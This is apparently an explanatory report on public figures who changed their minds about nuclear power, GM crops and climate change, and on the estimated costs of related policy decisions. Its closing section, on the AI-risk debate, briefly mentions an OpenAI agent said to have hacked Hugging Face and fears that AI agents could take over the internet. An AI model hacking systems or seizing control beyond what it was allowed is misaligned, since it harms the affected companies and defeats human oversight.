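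His new evidence was that a huge earthquake and tsunami had struck an old, badly designed plant and that, as far as anyone knew, nobody had received a lethal dose. He also cited a chart by the xkcd cartoonist, which put the average dose near Three Mile Island at one 625th of the 50-millisievert yearly limit for American radiation workers. That is 0.08 millisieverts, about what the average American receives in five days. He argued that countries that closed reactors would burn more fossil fuel, and that coal was 100 times worse on every measure. The published death rates per unit of electricity support him on coal. But the reactors were still releasing radiation when he wrote, so he was partly lucky that the early reports held up.

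On 30 March Monbiot debated Helen Caldicott, an Australian doctor and the best-known anti-nuclear campaigner. He then asked her for sources for fourteen of her statements, and published their e-mails as *Correspondence with Helen Caldicott* (2011). She sent nine documents, none of them a scientific paper, gave him colleagues' telephone numbers, and referred him to her own book and to Yablokov's book on Chernobyl. Her publisher protested that she was on a lecture tour without her papers and would supply references when she got home.

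In *Evidence Meltdown* (2011) Monbiot accused the anti-nuclear movement of citing anecdotes, cherry-picking studies and alleging a cover-up, which he called "the habits of climate change deniers". He was right to reject the most important claims of the anti-nuclear campaigner Helen Caldicott. Her figure of 985,000 deaths from Chernobyl had no sound basis, and the US National Academy of Sciences report she told him to read said nobody had detected inherited damage from radiation in humans, even among the families of Hiroshima survivors.

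Some of Caldicott's other statements had more support. She said that one X-ray of a pregnant woman's abdomen doubles the child's risk of leukaemia. Alice Stewart's British studies in the 1950s did find roughly a doubling, though later estimates put the increase nearer 40 percent. Monbiot's article gave only the cases that doctors could attribute to Chernobyl and left out the official projection of up to 4,000 deaths. Caldicott mentioned that projection in her reply, *How Nuclear Apologists Mislead World over Radiation* (2011), where she compared him to the tobacco industry and called his change of mind a "mysterious road-to-Damascus conversion".

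On 3 January 2013 Mark Lynas, a British writer on climate change, apologised at the Oxford Farming Conference for tearing up GM crop trials in the 1990s. *Policy Options* reprinted an edited version of the speech. He said that writing a book on global warming had taught him to read scientific papers, yet in 2008 he was still attacking GM crops in the *Guardian*. In a fuller text, quoted in the web discussion *Grow More GM, says former anti-GMO activist*, he also said he doubted he had read a peer-reviewed paper on biotechnology by then. A reader of the *Guardian* article asked whether he also opposed the wheel, because car companies marketed it.

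Lynas then did some reading and dropped his beliefs one by one. He had assumed that GM crops needed more chemicals and that only big companies gained from them, but he found that insect-resistant cotton and maize needed less insecticide and that farmers benefited greatly. He had also believed that "Terminator" seeds, designed to produce sterile plants, were stopping farmers from saving seed, but no company ever sold them. The National Academies later supported him on food safety. He did not mention resistant weeds, which were already a serious problem, and his claim that "the GM debate is over" applied at most to safety, as he later conceded.

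### Conversions in other directions

Supporters of GM crops seldom mention Thierry Vrain, who reassured the public about them for a Canadian government research station but turned against them after he retired. Caius Rommens, who led the development of a GM potato for the American company Simplot, disowned it in a 2018 book. Junichiro Koizumi supported nuclear power as prime minister of Japan but called for its abolition in 2013, after visiting a waste repository under construction in Finland. When Monbiot embraced nuclear power, the lukewarmer Matt Ridley joked that anyone who finds Monbiot agreeing with him should worry that he is wrong, and wrote that his own doubts about it were growing.

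Richard Muller's conversion has the best evidence behind it, because his team collected the data itself and published it. In October 2011 he accepted only that the world was warming. In July 2012 he told *New York Times* readers to "call me a converted skeptic" and said that humans were almost entirely the cause. His team had compared land temperatures back to 1753 with several possible causes, and carbon dioxide fitted best. A good fit alone is weak proof of a cause, and Judith Curry, who had worked on the team's earlier papers, declined to put her name on the one reporting this result. But a foundation run by the oil billionaire Charles Koch helped fund the work, so money does not explain the result.

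The blogger Anthony Watts promised in March 2011 to accept whatever Muller's team found, even if it proved him wrong. When the result came out that October, he rejected it, objecting to the period the team had analysed and to the publicity before peer review.

Jerry Taylor spent years disputing climate science on television for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. In a 2017 interview with *The Intercept* he said his doubts began in the early 2000s, after he told viewers that Hansen's 1988 forecast had failed. His opponent on the programme, Joe Romm, dared him to reread it. Taylor found that the sceptics who supplied his argument had used only the hottest of Hansen's three scenarios. In 1998 Patrick Michaels had shown Congress a graph with the other two removed. Taylor later accepted the argument for insuring against a small chance of disaster, and in 2015 he made a conservative case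 for a carbon tax.

Taylor said his sources had known they were misleading people. His account is useful because outsiders rarely hear such conversations, but it is one man's memory from more than a decade later. His rereading of Hansen was fair at the time, although even Hansen's middle scenario eventually proved too warm.

Patrick Moore, an early leader of Greenpeace, left the group in 1986. In 2006, while co-chairing a campaign that the nuclear industry paid for, he wrote in the *Washington Post* that nuclear power might save the planet from catastrophic climate change. But in 2014 he told a US Senate committee that there was no scientific proof that humans were the dominant cause of recent warming. He cited an ice age 450 million years ago, when the air held about ten times as much carbon dioxide. The sun was several percent dimmer then, however, and a large continent lay over the South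 Pole, both of which made an ice age more likely.

James Lovelock, the British scientist who proposed that the Earth behaves like a living organism, wrote in the *Independent* in January 2006 that billions of people would die this century and that the few surviving "breeding pairs" would live in the Arctic. In April 2012 he told the American broadcaster MSNBC that he had been alarmist and had extrapolated too far. He still expected warming, but at a slower pace.

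He was right to withdraw the forecast, which went far beyond anything in the IPCC's reports, but his reason was poor. He said the world had hardly warmed since 2000, but record years soon ended that apparent pause. People can move to a better position for a bad reason, so a change of mind is weak evidence even for the argument that produced it.

### The Finnish Greens

Finland's Green party quit coalition governments in 2002 and 2014 because those governments approved new reactors. In May 2022 its congress voted by a large majority to support nuclear power, including longer lives for existing reactors and easier approval of small new ones. A group of members interested in science had argued for this for years, mainly because of climate change.

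A party vote is better evidence than a celebrity's column, since hundreds of delegates had to be persuadable and they were not chosen for their fame. But the vote does not show how much the scientific evidence mattered, because Russia had invaded Ukraine three months earlier, energy prices were high and Finnish voters had become much keener on reactors. The Green parties of Germany and Austria had the same scientific reports and continued to oppose nuclear power.

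Outsiders can also report a change of mind that never happened. In 2014 the BBC reported that Friends of the Earth no longer opposed nuclear power. In an article in *The Ecologist*, excerpted by the University of Chicago's *Featured Topics*, Neil Crumpton objected that the group was still firmly against it.

### The Ecomodernist Manifesto

In April 2015 Brand, Lynas and 16 others published *An Ecomodernist Manifesto*. The others included Roger Pielke Jr. and the founders of the Breakthrough Institute, Ted Nordhaus and Michael Shellenberger. Ecomodernists want to protect nature through intensive technology. They argue that people can leave more of the planet alone if they live in cities, grow more food on less land and draw their energy from concentrated sources such as nuclear power.

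The plan depends on "decoupling" growth from environmental damage. In relative decoupling, damage grows more slowly than the economy, while in absolute decoupling, damage falls as the economy grows. An economy that grows by 2 percent a year is about 2.7 times as large after 50 years, so the damage done by each unit of output must fall by about 63 percent to keep total damage from rising. *An Ecomodernist Manifesto* argues that total damage could peak and decline this century.

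The historian Jeremy Caradonna and a group of degrowth supporters, who want rich countries to produce and consume less, published a reply that spring. They argued that rich countries had largely moved their dirty industries abroad and, correctly, that the world's use of materials was still rising. The manifesto has some support on carbon, because Corinne Le Quéré and colleagues found in 2019 that 18 developed countries had cut their emissions over the previous decade, even counting those from imported goods, though global emissions were still rising.

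Monbiot attacked the manifesto too, in September 2015. He agreed with it about nuclear power but said it showed little knowledge of farming, since small farms often grow more food per hectare than large ones, and gave too little weight to peasants losing their land. Some climate sceptics liked its faith in technology but complained that it still treated warming as a reason to give up fossil fuels. The strength of that complaint depends on how good the evidence is that warming is harmless.

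The British launch that month featured Owen Paterson, a former environment secretary who had played down climate change. Lynas publicly called the event a screw-up. The signatories' disagreement over how much to worry about warming grew much wider in 2020. That April Lynas published *Our Final Warning*, which said that on the present course the world could pass 2 degrees in the early 2030s and 4 degrees by about 2075. In June Shellenberger published *Apocalypse Never* and apologised "on behalf of environmentalists everywhere" for a climate scare. He accepted that humans were warming the climate but denied that this was the most serious environmental problem.

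Tom Wigley, a former head of the Climatic Research Unit, praised Shellenberger's book, and John Tierney reviewed it warmly in the *Wall Street Journal*. Peter Gleick, an American water scientist, accused the book in Yale Climate Connections of attacking claims that few scientists had made. Zeke Hausfather, who then worked at the institute Shellenberger had co-founded, said that an article promoting the book mixed accurate, misleading and false statements. Shellenberger was right that deaths from natural disasters had fallen and that warming would not end the human race, but he was wrong to say that climate change was not making disasters worse, since heatwaves and extreme rainfall have become more intense.

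Lynas's dates now look too early, because they were based on the kind of emissions path that scenario designers have since called implausible. Within five years of signing the same manifesto, two people had erred in opposite directions. In 2025 Nordhaus wrote that he had also stopped being a "climate catastrophist", partly because expected warming had fallen.

### Money and vanity

Converts often gain authority from how important they were to their old side, so former allies dispute that importance. In GMWatch's *Background Briefing* (2013), 19 environmentalists said that Lynas had never been a founder or leader of the anti-GM movement. Lynas replied in Discover's *Mark Lynas Responds to His Detractors* that he had said only that he "helped to start" it. But GMWatch quotes him telling an audience in Norwich, a month before his Oxford speech, that he "really was one of the founders". Greenpeace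 likewise denies that Moore was one of its founders. Muller told the *Huffington Post* in 2011 that he had never been a climate sceptic, less than a year before he called himself a converted one. These disputes affect how surprising the conversions were, but they aren't evidence about GM crops or the climate.

Accusations about money usually rested on less evidence. Monbiot made one four months before his conversion. In *A Charming Falsehood* (2010) he showed that Brand had wrongly said that DDT was "banned worldwide", when the international treaty still allows its use against malaria. He then suggested that Brand was serving his consulting firm's clients, who reportedly included ExxonMobil, Shell, Dow and Cargill. The journalist Keith Kloor, in Discover's *Monbiot vs Brand, Cont'd*, thought that Monbiot had won the argument until he brought up the clients. Oil companies had nothing to gain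 from Brand's support for reactors. In April 2011, CounterPunch's *The UN Would Never Lie to George Monbiot* hinted that Monbiot was a "shill for the nuclear industry".

Matthews (2013) recounts in *The Repentant Environmentalist* that leaked e-mails showed in 2011 that EuropaBio, a biotechnology lobby group, was looking for prominent people to act as ambassadors. Critics suspected that Lynas was one of them, but he denied any link. He then accused the Soil Association, which promotes organic farming, of paying GMWatch to smear him. The payment turned out to be a £200 subscription, and Lynas withdrew the charge and apologised. In *Lynas, lies, and marketing*, Matthews (2018) preferred to explain Lynas by his "talent for selling himself".

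A paid convert would probably adopt the payer's whole programme, and most of these people did not. Monbiot still called the men who ran the nuclear industry liars, and in his 2016 Guardian column *Nuclear power* he supported reactors in general but opposed the one planned at Hinkley Point. Lynas changed his mind about GM crops but became no less worried about the climate. There is more reason to suspect Moore, who worked for the logging and nuclear industries, although pay from the nuclear industry would not explain why he began to doubt the danger of carbon dioxide.

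### What a count of conversions would need

The public hears about the converts who make good stories. Resurgence's *Renewable Revolution* calls Monbiot's Fukushima column the most widely read of his career. A columnist who looked at the same evidence and kept his old opinion would not have drawn as many readers. A conversion story may also help to persuade people. In *Conversion messages and attitude change*, Lyons, Hasell and colleagues (2019) showed Americans different versions of Lynas's case for GM crops. The Annenberg Public Policy Center, where the researchers had worked, reports that the version in which he set out his old beliefs and refuted them worked better than a plain argument. People found the arguments stronger, but did not find Lynas more credible.

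A useful count of converts would start with a list of people drawn up before anyone knew who would change their mind, such as everyone who signed an open letter in a given year. It would record those who kept their views as well as those who changed them in either direction. Suppose 600 campaigners oppose GM crops, 100 support them, and a tenth of each group changes sides. Newspapers could then find 60 converts to GM crops and only 10 converts against them, although people in both groups were equally likely to change sides.

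Conversions also count for more when people reach their new views separately. Brand and Lynas presented a television film together in 2010 and signed the same manifesto in 2015, so their agreement is weaker evidence than that of two strangers would be. How much each person understood beforehand matters too. By his own account, Lynas had read almost nothing on biotechnology by 2008, so his change of mind shows that reading affected one poorly informed opponent. The conversion of a toxicologist who had spent years testing GM food would be stronger evidence. No well-known study has followed campaigners or scientists in any of the three disputes over several years, as Mildenberger and Leiserowitz did with the public.

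## What the disputes did to policy, and what the policies cost

Monbiot and Lynas both argued that their former allies had done harm by frightening governments into rejecting useful technologies. Climate campaigners say deniers did harm by persuading governments to wait. To test either claim, researchers have to show that the warnings or doubts changed a decision, then estimate what would have happened otherwise. Nobody can observe that, so every estimate of the cost depends on a model or a comparison.

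### Germany closes its reactors

In autumn 2010 Angela Merkel's government extended the lives of Germany's 17 reactors by an average of 12 years, loosening a phase-out that an earlier coalition of Social Democrats and Greens had agreed with the industry. The Fukushima accident happened less than five months later. Merkel ordered the oldest reactors off the grid within days, and at the end of June 2011 parliament voted by 513 to 79 to close all 17 by 2022. The evidence about German reactors had hardly changed. The government's reactor safety commission reported in May that they were better protected than Fukushima against floods and power failures. But voters were alarmed, and two weeks after the accident Merkel's party lost power in the state of Baden-Württemberg, which it had governed for 58 years, to a coalition led by the Greens.

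*The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2022) gives the most thorough estimate of the cost. It uses a machine-learning model, trained on data from 2010 to 2019, to predict each power plant's hourly output from demand, fuel prices, renewable output and grid limits. It then compares the predictions with the reactors closed and with them still open. Coal and imported electricity replaced most of the lost nuclear output, even allowing for faster investment in renewables. The phase-out cost €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly from deaths caused by air pollution.

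A 2019 draft of the same study estimated about 1,100 deaths a year and a cost of about $12 billion, more than the published range. These deaths are calculated, as are those attributed to low doses of radiation, and the cost in euros also depends on the value assigned to each life.

Closing the reactors reduced the risk of an accident. By 2011 the world's reactors had run for a combined total of about 14,500 years, with two disasters on the scale of Chernobyl or Fukushima. At that rate, ten German reactors would have one about every 700 years. If it cost €500 billion, more than the Japanese government expects Fukushima to cost, the average loss would be roughly €0.7 billion a year. A country may reasonably pay more than the average loss to avoid a catastrophe, as people do when they buy insurance, but even the lowest estimate of the phase-out's annual cost is more than four times that loss.

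The estimate has two weaknesses. The European Union caps emissions from power plants, so extra carbon dioxide from German coal may have forced cuts elsewhere, although those cuts would not have helped people who breathed the soot. The coalition that first agreed the phase-out also introduced the subsidies that helped make solar power cheap. If winning support for those subsidies required opposition to nuclear power, the phase-out had a large benefit that a model of German power plants cannot measure.

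WePlanet (2026), an environmental group that campaigns for nuclear power, estimates the toll at 24,000 premature deaths and 950 million tonnes of carbon dioxide by March 2026. That is about 1,600 deaths a year, well above the economists' draft figure. Because it comes from a campaign group, the estimate deserves the same caution as Fairlie and Sumner's for Chernobyl.

The phase-out was popular for years. *Out of phase* (Deschenes, 2022), by one of the three economists, reports that 81 percent of Germans supported it in 2015. Deschenes suggests this is because people can picture a nuclear accident but cannot trace a death from air pollution to a particular power plant. By the time the last three reactors closed in April 2023, Russia had invaded Ukraine, and 59 percent of respondents in a national poll opposed closing them.

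### Japan's shutdown

Japan had stopped almost all its reactors by 2012 and restarted very few before 2016. *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019) linked the shutdowns to deaths from cold. Utilities burned imported fuel instead and raised their prices, so households used less electricity and more people died in very cold weather. The paper estimated about 1,280 extra deaths between 2011 and 2014 in 21 cities with 28 percent of Japan's population, or about 4,600 nationwide if the rest of the country responded in the same way.

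In a summary of the study, the researchers compared the extrapolated deaths from higher electricity prices with the accident's toll, which they put at 130 projected radiation deaths and 1,232 deaths from the evacuation. The certified toll in Fukushima Prefecture has since passed 2,300, but the extrapolated toll from higher prices is still larger. The claim that higher prices killed more people than the accident depends on the extrapolation, since the figure for the 21 cities alone is smaller than the accident's toll. The claim does not appear in the abstract of the revised paper, *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production*.

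Japan's government also asked people to save electricity, so price was not the only reason they used less. The economists Guojun He and Takanao Tanaka found that these campaigns raised deaths on very hot days, because people turned off their air conditioning. Their result supports the conclusion that the shutdown killed people, but it makes it harder to tell how many of the deaths were due to higher prices.

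Japan's shutdown was partly justified, because regulators had missed a serious danger at Fukushima Daiichi. In 2008 engineers at Tepco, the plant's operator, calculated that a tsunami of up to 15.7 metres could strike it, while its defences assumed about 6 metres. Managers asked for more study instead of building a higher wall. The wave that hit in 2011 was about as high as the engineers had calculated. By 2023 the government expected compensation and clean-up to cost 23.4 trillion yen, over $150 billion. Regulators had good reason to check every other plant after that, but checking did not require keeping most of them closed for a decade.

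### The cost of building reactors

The nuclear industry's costs were out of control before any of the famous accidents, though supporters of nuclear power often blame fear for its decline. American utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they ordered between the start of 1974 and the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. The US Department of Energy found that reactors begun between 1966 and 1977 cost on average about three times the original estimates. Growth in electricity demand also slowed sharply after the 1973 oil crisis, so utilities needed fewer plants.

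Critics of regulation are partly right that fear produced safety rules that raised the cost of reactors. Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology concluded in 2020 that safety requirements explained some of the rise in American costs, but that falling productivity on building sites and higher spending on engineering and supervision explained much of it. Costs have also risen sharply in countries whose governments wanted reactors. France began building one at Flamanville in 2007 with a budget of €3.3 billion and connected it to the grid in December 2024, twelve years late and at about four times the price. Finland's Olkiluoto 3 took about 18 years. But South Korea built the same designs repeatedly and reported falling costs, so high costs are not inevitable.

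In 2013 Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen calculated that nuclear power had prevented about 1.8 million deaths from air pollution by replacing fossil fuels. Twice as many reactors might have saved a similar number again. But the false alarm can be blamed only for the reactors that weren't built because of fear, and nobody has a good estimate of how many there were.

### The nuclear reversals of 2025 and 2026

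Several governments have now softened their opposition to nuclear power. Belgium's parliament voted in May 2025 to repeal the country's 2003 phase-out law. Denmark began to reconsider its 1985 ban. Germany stopped resisting French efforts to have nuclear power treated like renewables in European law. In January 2026 Chancellor Friedrich Merz called Germany's phase-out a serious strategic mistake, but the country has not reopened any reactors.

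Japan's energy plan of February 2025 dropped the aim of relying on nuclear power as little as possible, and in January 2026 Tepco restarted a reactor for the first time since the Fukushima accident. Taiwan closed its last reactor in May 2025. A referendum that August on reopening it failed because too few people voted, although about three quarters of those who did were in favour.

In May 2025, President Trump ordered officials to aim to quadruple US nuclear capacity by 2050. The National Law Review's *What We Are Reading* (2026) reports that by November 2025 regulators had issued a construction permit for four small reactors at a Dow chemical plant in Texas. The reactors still have to be built, and the test will be whether the builders can keep to their budget.

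Gas prices, the war in Ukraine and rising demand for electricity mostly explain these reversals. Estimates of radiation deaths had hardly changed since 2011, so the new policies are no better evidence about the danger of reactors than the phase-outs were.

### Europe's moratorium on GM crops

The European Union approved no new GM crops between October 1998 and May 2004. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2003, and a WTO panel ruled in 2006 that the EU had caused "undue delay". It also ruled against bans in six member countries because they were not based on proper risk assessments. Both sides have overstated the result. The panel did not decide whether GM food was safe, and it declined to say whether the precautionary principle was a general rule of international law.

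American maize growers estimated that they lost about $300 million a year in sales to Europe. Julian Park and colleagues at the University of Reading estimated in 2011 that Europe's own farmers were giving up €443 million to €929 million a year by not growing GM crops. Their estimate depends on farmers being able to sell the harvest, which was doubtful while supermarkets refused GM ingredients.

In 2015 the EU let member countries ban the cultivation of GM crops for reasons such as farm policy or land use, even where its food safety agency had found no danger. Nineteen countries used this power for all or part of their territory. A government could now object to the effect of GM crops on farming without claiming that they were poisonous. European farmers kept feeding their animals millions of tonnes of imported GM soya, so the policy gave little protection to shoppers, who still bought meat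 and milk from those animals.

In 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that gene-edited plants were subject to the GM rules. On 17 June 2026 the European Parliament approved a law to replace that position (European Parliament, *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed*, 2026). The vote was 431 to 201, with 29 abstentions (Food Ingredients First, *NGT update*, 2026). The law entered into force on 16 July 2026, but most of it will apply only from July 2028 (Mondaq, *EU Regulation On Gene-edited Plants Enters Into Force*, 2026).

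The law creates two categories. The first covers plants with small changes that could have arisen naturally or through ordinary breeding, which the law will treat like conventional plants once officials have verified them. The second covers the rest, which stay under GM rules and which countries may still ban from cultivation. The Brussels Times' *New EU genomic plant law provides for stricter labels* adds that even seed bags for the lightly edited plants must carry a label, and that organic farmers may not use either kind.

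Plants edited to tolerate herbicides cannot join the lighter category, which fits the evidence on resistant weeds. Plants that make a known insecticide are also excluded, although insect-resistant crops have the best record of reducing chemical use. The law also leaves edited farm animals and microbes without a route to approval (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, 2026, *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU*). Organic groups failed to stop patents on the seeds, but the European Commission must study the effect of patents within a year.

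### Zambia's maize and India's aubergines

In 2002 a drought left nearly three million Zambians short of food. President Levy Mwanawasa refused American maize because some of it was GM, and called it poison. Zambian scientists backed him on precautionary grounds, noting that Zambians eat far more maize than Americans do. Officials also feared that GM grain would get into the fields and harm exports to Europe. Andrew Natsios, head of the US government's aid agency, accused environmental groups of endangering millions of lives.

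Several of Zambia's neighbours accepted the GM maize once it was milled, because flour cannot be planted. Milling would have addressed Zambia's concern about its exports but not its concern about health. The World Food Programme removed its GM stocks from Zambia and found other food. Given what scientists knew about GM maize, the refusal was a serious mistake, but no reliable study has counted deaths caused by it, so claims that it killed thousands are unsupported.

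Comparing India and Bangladesh gives a much better measure of the losses from caution. An Indian company developed Bt brinjal, an aubergine that resists a caterpillar farmers otherwise spray against dozens of times a season. India's regulator cleared it in October 2009. The environment minister, Jairam Ramesh, then held public meetings and in February 2010 suspended its release indefinitely, citing disagreement among scientists and opposition from state governments.

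Bangladesh approved the same Bt aubergine technology in 2013. In 2017 and 2018 the International Food Policy Research Institute ran a randomised trial with 1,200 farmers in 200 villages. Those who received Bt seed harvested about 50 percent more saleable aubergines, and the toxicity of the pesticides they used fell by more than half. Growers who already had symptoms consistent with pesticide poisoning reported fewer of them. The trial covered one season, and farmers also received training, so an ordinary grower may gain less. Still, it is evidence that India's suspension cost farmers income and exposed them to more pesticide. Some Indian farmers have since planted the crop illegally.

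### Golden Rice

Golden Rice contains genes that make beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Its inventors, Ingo Potrykus and Peter Beyer, announced it in 2000. The World Health Organization estimates that a lack of vitamin A blinds 250,000 to 500,000 children a year, and that half of them die within a year of losing their sight. The Nobel laureates who wrote to Greenpeace in 2016 asked it to end its campaign against the rice and suggested that the campaign might be a crime against humanity.

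The best-known estimate of the loss came in 2014 from the economists Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman, who calculated that India had lost at least 1.4 million years of healthy life since 2002 because of the delay. They also calculated that the perceived dangers of the rice would have to amount to about $200 million a year to justify waiting, given that a government can approve a crop later but may not be able to undo its spread. They thought this figure showed how much influence opponents had.

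The estimate assumes that the rice was ready in 2002. The first version contained little beta-carotene, and a much better one appeared only in 2005. In 2016 the anthropologist Glenn Stone and his colleague Dominic Glover argued that breeders, not activists, were the main cause of the delay, because the Golden Rice in Philippine trials yielded less than ordinary varieties. Indian researchers reported in 2017 that one of the inserted genes also stunted a popular Indian variety. The estimate comes to about 140,000 life-years lost per year of delay, so if the rice could not have reached farmers before 2010, the loss over the same decade falls to under 300,000.

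Potrykus blamed regulation for much of the delay, since strict rules kept early plants in greenhouses and made each new version expensive to test. Activists destroyed a Philippine field trial in 2013, but that accounts for only months of the delay. Vitamin A capsules reduced the deficiency in some countries while breeders worked on the rice, so Golden Rice would have done less good there.

The Philippines became the first country to approve the rice for planting in 2021. In April 2024 its Court of Appeals withdrew the permit, together with one for Bt aubergine, after farmers and campaigners petitioned against them. The judges cited conflicting scientific views on safety and weak plans for monitoring the crops. Under Philippine court rules, judges must apply the precautionary principle when full scientific certainty is lacking, so opponents had only to show that doubt remained, without proving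 harm. The opponents did cause this part of the delay, because by then the rice was ready and farmers had harvested it.

### Kyoto and the campaigns of doubt

On 25 July 1997 the US Senate voted 95 to 0 for a resolution by Robert Byrd and Chuck Hagel. It opposed any climate treaty that bound rich countries without binding developing ones in the same period, or that would seriously harm the American economy. The Clinton administration signed the Kyoto Protocol, which set binding emissions limits only for rich countries, but never sent it to the Senate. George W. Bush rejected it in 2001.

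Critics of Exxon sometimes blame this on denial, but the resolution did not dispute the science, and supporters of climate action such as John Kerry voted for it. Exxon's lobby group, the Global Climate Coalition, helped pay for a $13 million advertising campaign that year whose main arguments were about fairness and petrol prices.

The evidence that the lobby influenced Bush is stronger. In notes for a June 2001 meeting with the coalition, State Department officials wrote that Bush had rejected Kyoto partly because of the coalition's advice. Philip Cooney, a former lobbyist for the American Petroleum Institute, became chief of staff of the White House's environmental council and edited government climate reports to stress uncertainty. He resigned after the *New York Times* exposed this in 2005, and went to work for ExxonMobil.

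Only one study has put a dollar figure on the damage from the lobbying. Kyle Meng and Ashwin Rode examined the 2009 bill to cap American emissions, which passed the House but died in the Senate. They estimated in 2019 that lobbying by companies had cut the bill's chance of becoming law by 13 percentage points, which implied an expected $60 billion in climate damage. The estimate covers lobbying, which need not involve spreading doubt, since a coal company can oppose a bill on cost alone.

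The Kyoto targets would have had a tiny direct effect on warming. To meet its own target, the United States would have had to emit roughly 4 billion tonnes less carbon dioxide between 2008 and 2012. By the IPCC's central estimate, 1,000 billion tonnes warm the world by about 0.45 degrees, so the cut would have prevented about 0.002 degrees of warming.

A long delay by the whole world matters much more. The world now emits about 40 billion tonnes a year, so starting the same path of cuts ten years later adds 400 billion tonnes and about 0.18 degrees. If that raised warming in 2100 from 2.6 to 2.8 degrees, and damage grows with the square of the warming, Nordhaus's recent model implies a further loss of about 0.4 percent of world output, and Howard and Sterner's higher figures imply about 0.9 percent. At today's output that is roughly $400 billion to $1 trillion a year. Nobody knows how much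 of the delay to blame on doubt. If doubt caused a tenth of it, the loss due to doubt is $40 billion to $100 billion a year.

### The endangerment finding

In December 2009 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) found that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare. The Supreme Court had decided two years earlier that the agency could not refuse to consider the question for reasons unrelated to science. PBS's *Groups sue Trump's EPA over repeal of rule that supported climate protections* calls the finding the legal basis of nearly all climate regulation under the Clean Air Act.

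In August 2025 the EPA proposed to repeal its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare, arguing partly that the science was too uncertain. The agency relied on a report by five scientists whom the Department of Energy had chosen, including Judith Curry and Ross McKitrick. More than 85 climate scientists published a long rebuttal, and the National Academies concluded that the evidence of harm was beyond scientific dispute. According to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program, a federal court declared in January 2026 that the group had broken the law on open meetings, public records and balanced membership.

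The EPA then left climate science out of its final rule, as *The Legal Case Against the EPA's Rescission of the Endangerment Finding* notes. It argued that the Clean Air Act gave it no authority over greenhouse gases and that limits on American vehicles would be futile. The most prominent attempt to base policy on doubts about the science therefore failed, but the repeal went ahead on other grounds. The agency claims the repeal will save taxpayers more than $1.3 trillion, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Health, environmental groups sue EPA over Trump administration change to climate rules* (2026). A fair account would subtract the cost of the extra fuel drivers will buy and of the damage from the extra warming.

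The EPA's repeal of its 2009 endangerment finding took effect on 20 April 2026 (Chemnick 2026, *Endangerment finding takes effect, spotlight shifts to courts*). Twenty-four states, along with health and environmental groups, have challenged it in the federal appeals court in Washington. Jones Day's *Challenges to EPA's Repeal of the 2009 Endangerment Finding* (2026) describes a motion to delay the main arguments after opponents asked the EPA to reconsider. In August Anthony Watts's sceptical blog, Watts Up With That?, complained in *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (2026) that the court had still not set a timetable. On 5 October the judges refused a request from a group of young people to suspend the repeal while their case proceeds (Lotshaw 2026, *Youths Lose Bid To Stay Repeal Of Climate Finding*), so it remained in force that autumn with its legality undecided.

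If the courts accept the EPA's reading of the Clean Air Act, no later president could use the Act to regulate greenhouse gases without new legislation. The effect on emissions is harder to predict, since cheap renewables and the decline of coal do not depend on this rule. One analysis reported by The National Law Review forecasts that American energy emissions will fall by about 2 percent in 2026.

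### Comparing the losses

| Decision | Type of error | Estimated loss | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing German reactors | Mostly false alarm | €3–8 billion a year | Value of lives lost, side benefits for solar power |
| Keeping Japanese reactors shut | Mixed | 1,280 deaths in 21 cities over four years | Effect of prices as against appeals to save power |
| Delaying Golden Rice in India | False alarm, partly | Up to 1.4 million life-years | When the rice would have been ready |
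| Weak tsunami defences at Fukushima | Miss | 23.4 trillion yen and over 2,300 deaths | Future clean-up costs |
| Ten-year delay in world emission cuts | Miss | 0.4–0.9% of world output a year by 2100 | Damage per degree, share due to doubt |

The climate loss is the largest, but the hardest to attribute to denial. The loss from Golden Rice could be the largest from any of the false alarms or a small one, depending on a single date. The German figure is the best supported of the model-based estimates, because the researchers could check their model against years of hourly data.

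A government that overestimates one danger can also neglect another. Germany overestimated the danger from its reactors and, in the same decision, neglected the danger from coal smoke.

Climate change is the least reversible of the losses. A government can approve a crop or a reactor later, but the warming from carbon dioxide lasts for centuries, and a melted ice sheet will not grow back on any timescale that matters to people. Opponents of GM crops make a similar argument about escaped genes, and the herbicide-tolerant grass still growing wild in Oregon gives it some support. So far, though, escaped genes have done little damage.

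Policies that are legally reversible can become hard to reverse in practice. Belgium was able to extend the lives of two reactors by ten years because they were still running. Germany has been dismantling its closed reactors.

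## How the AI debate uses the three precedents

Both sides of the argument over artificial intelligence (AI) appeal to these losses. They disagree mainly about whether AI systems more capable than people could escape human control and kill most or all of humanity. People who think the danger is exaggerated point to failed climate forecasts and to reactors that were never built because people feared them, while those who take it seriously point to Exxon and to the decades lost on climate change.

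### The hoax posts

In early September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude. Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* quotes his accusation that Anthropic and its rival OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents like the one from OpenAI that had hacked the company Hugging Face in July could take over the internet. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, supported him.

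President Trump replied two days later in posts quoted by Hindustan Times. He called an AI takeover a hoax "even wilder" than the "Global Warming Scam", and said the people warning of it were "the same people" who had said climate change would end the world. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) reports that he phoned Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, during an interview that day, and that the two agreed there was too much alarmism. Huang would lose sales if AI companies slowed down. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump's adviser David Sacks had already blamed a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex".

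The posts draw on a reasonable argument that people who have raised one false alarm deserve less trust when they raise another. This applies only if the earlier warnings were wrong and the same people are giving the new ones. But the world has warmed roughly as mainstream scientists projected, and the climate and AI warnings come mostly from different people. In *Existential Risks in an Age of Science*, the philosopher Eric Schliesser (2026) calls the two groups "almost completely distinct". Coxon himself told Fox News that climate change was a lesser threat than runaway AI.

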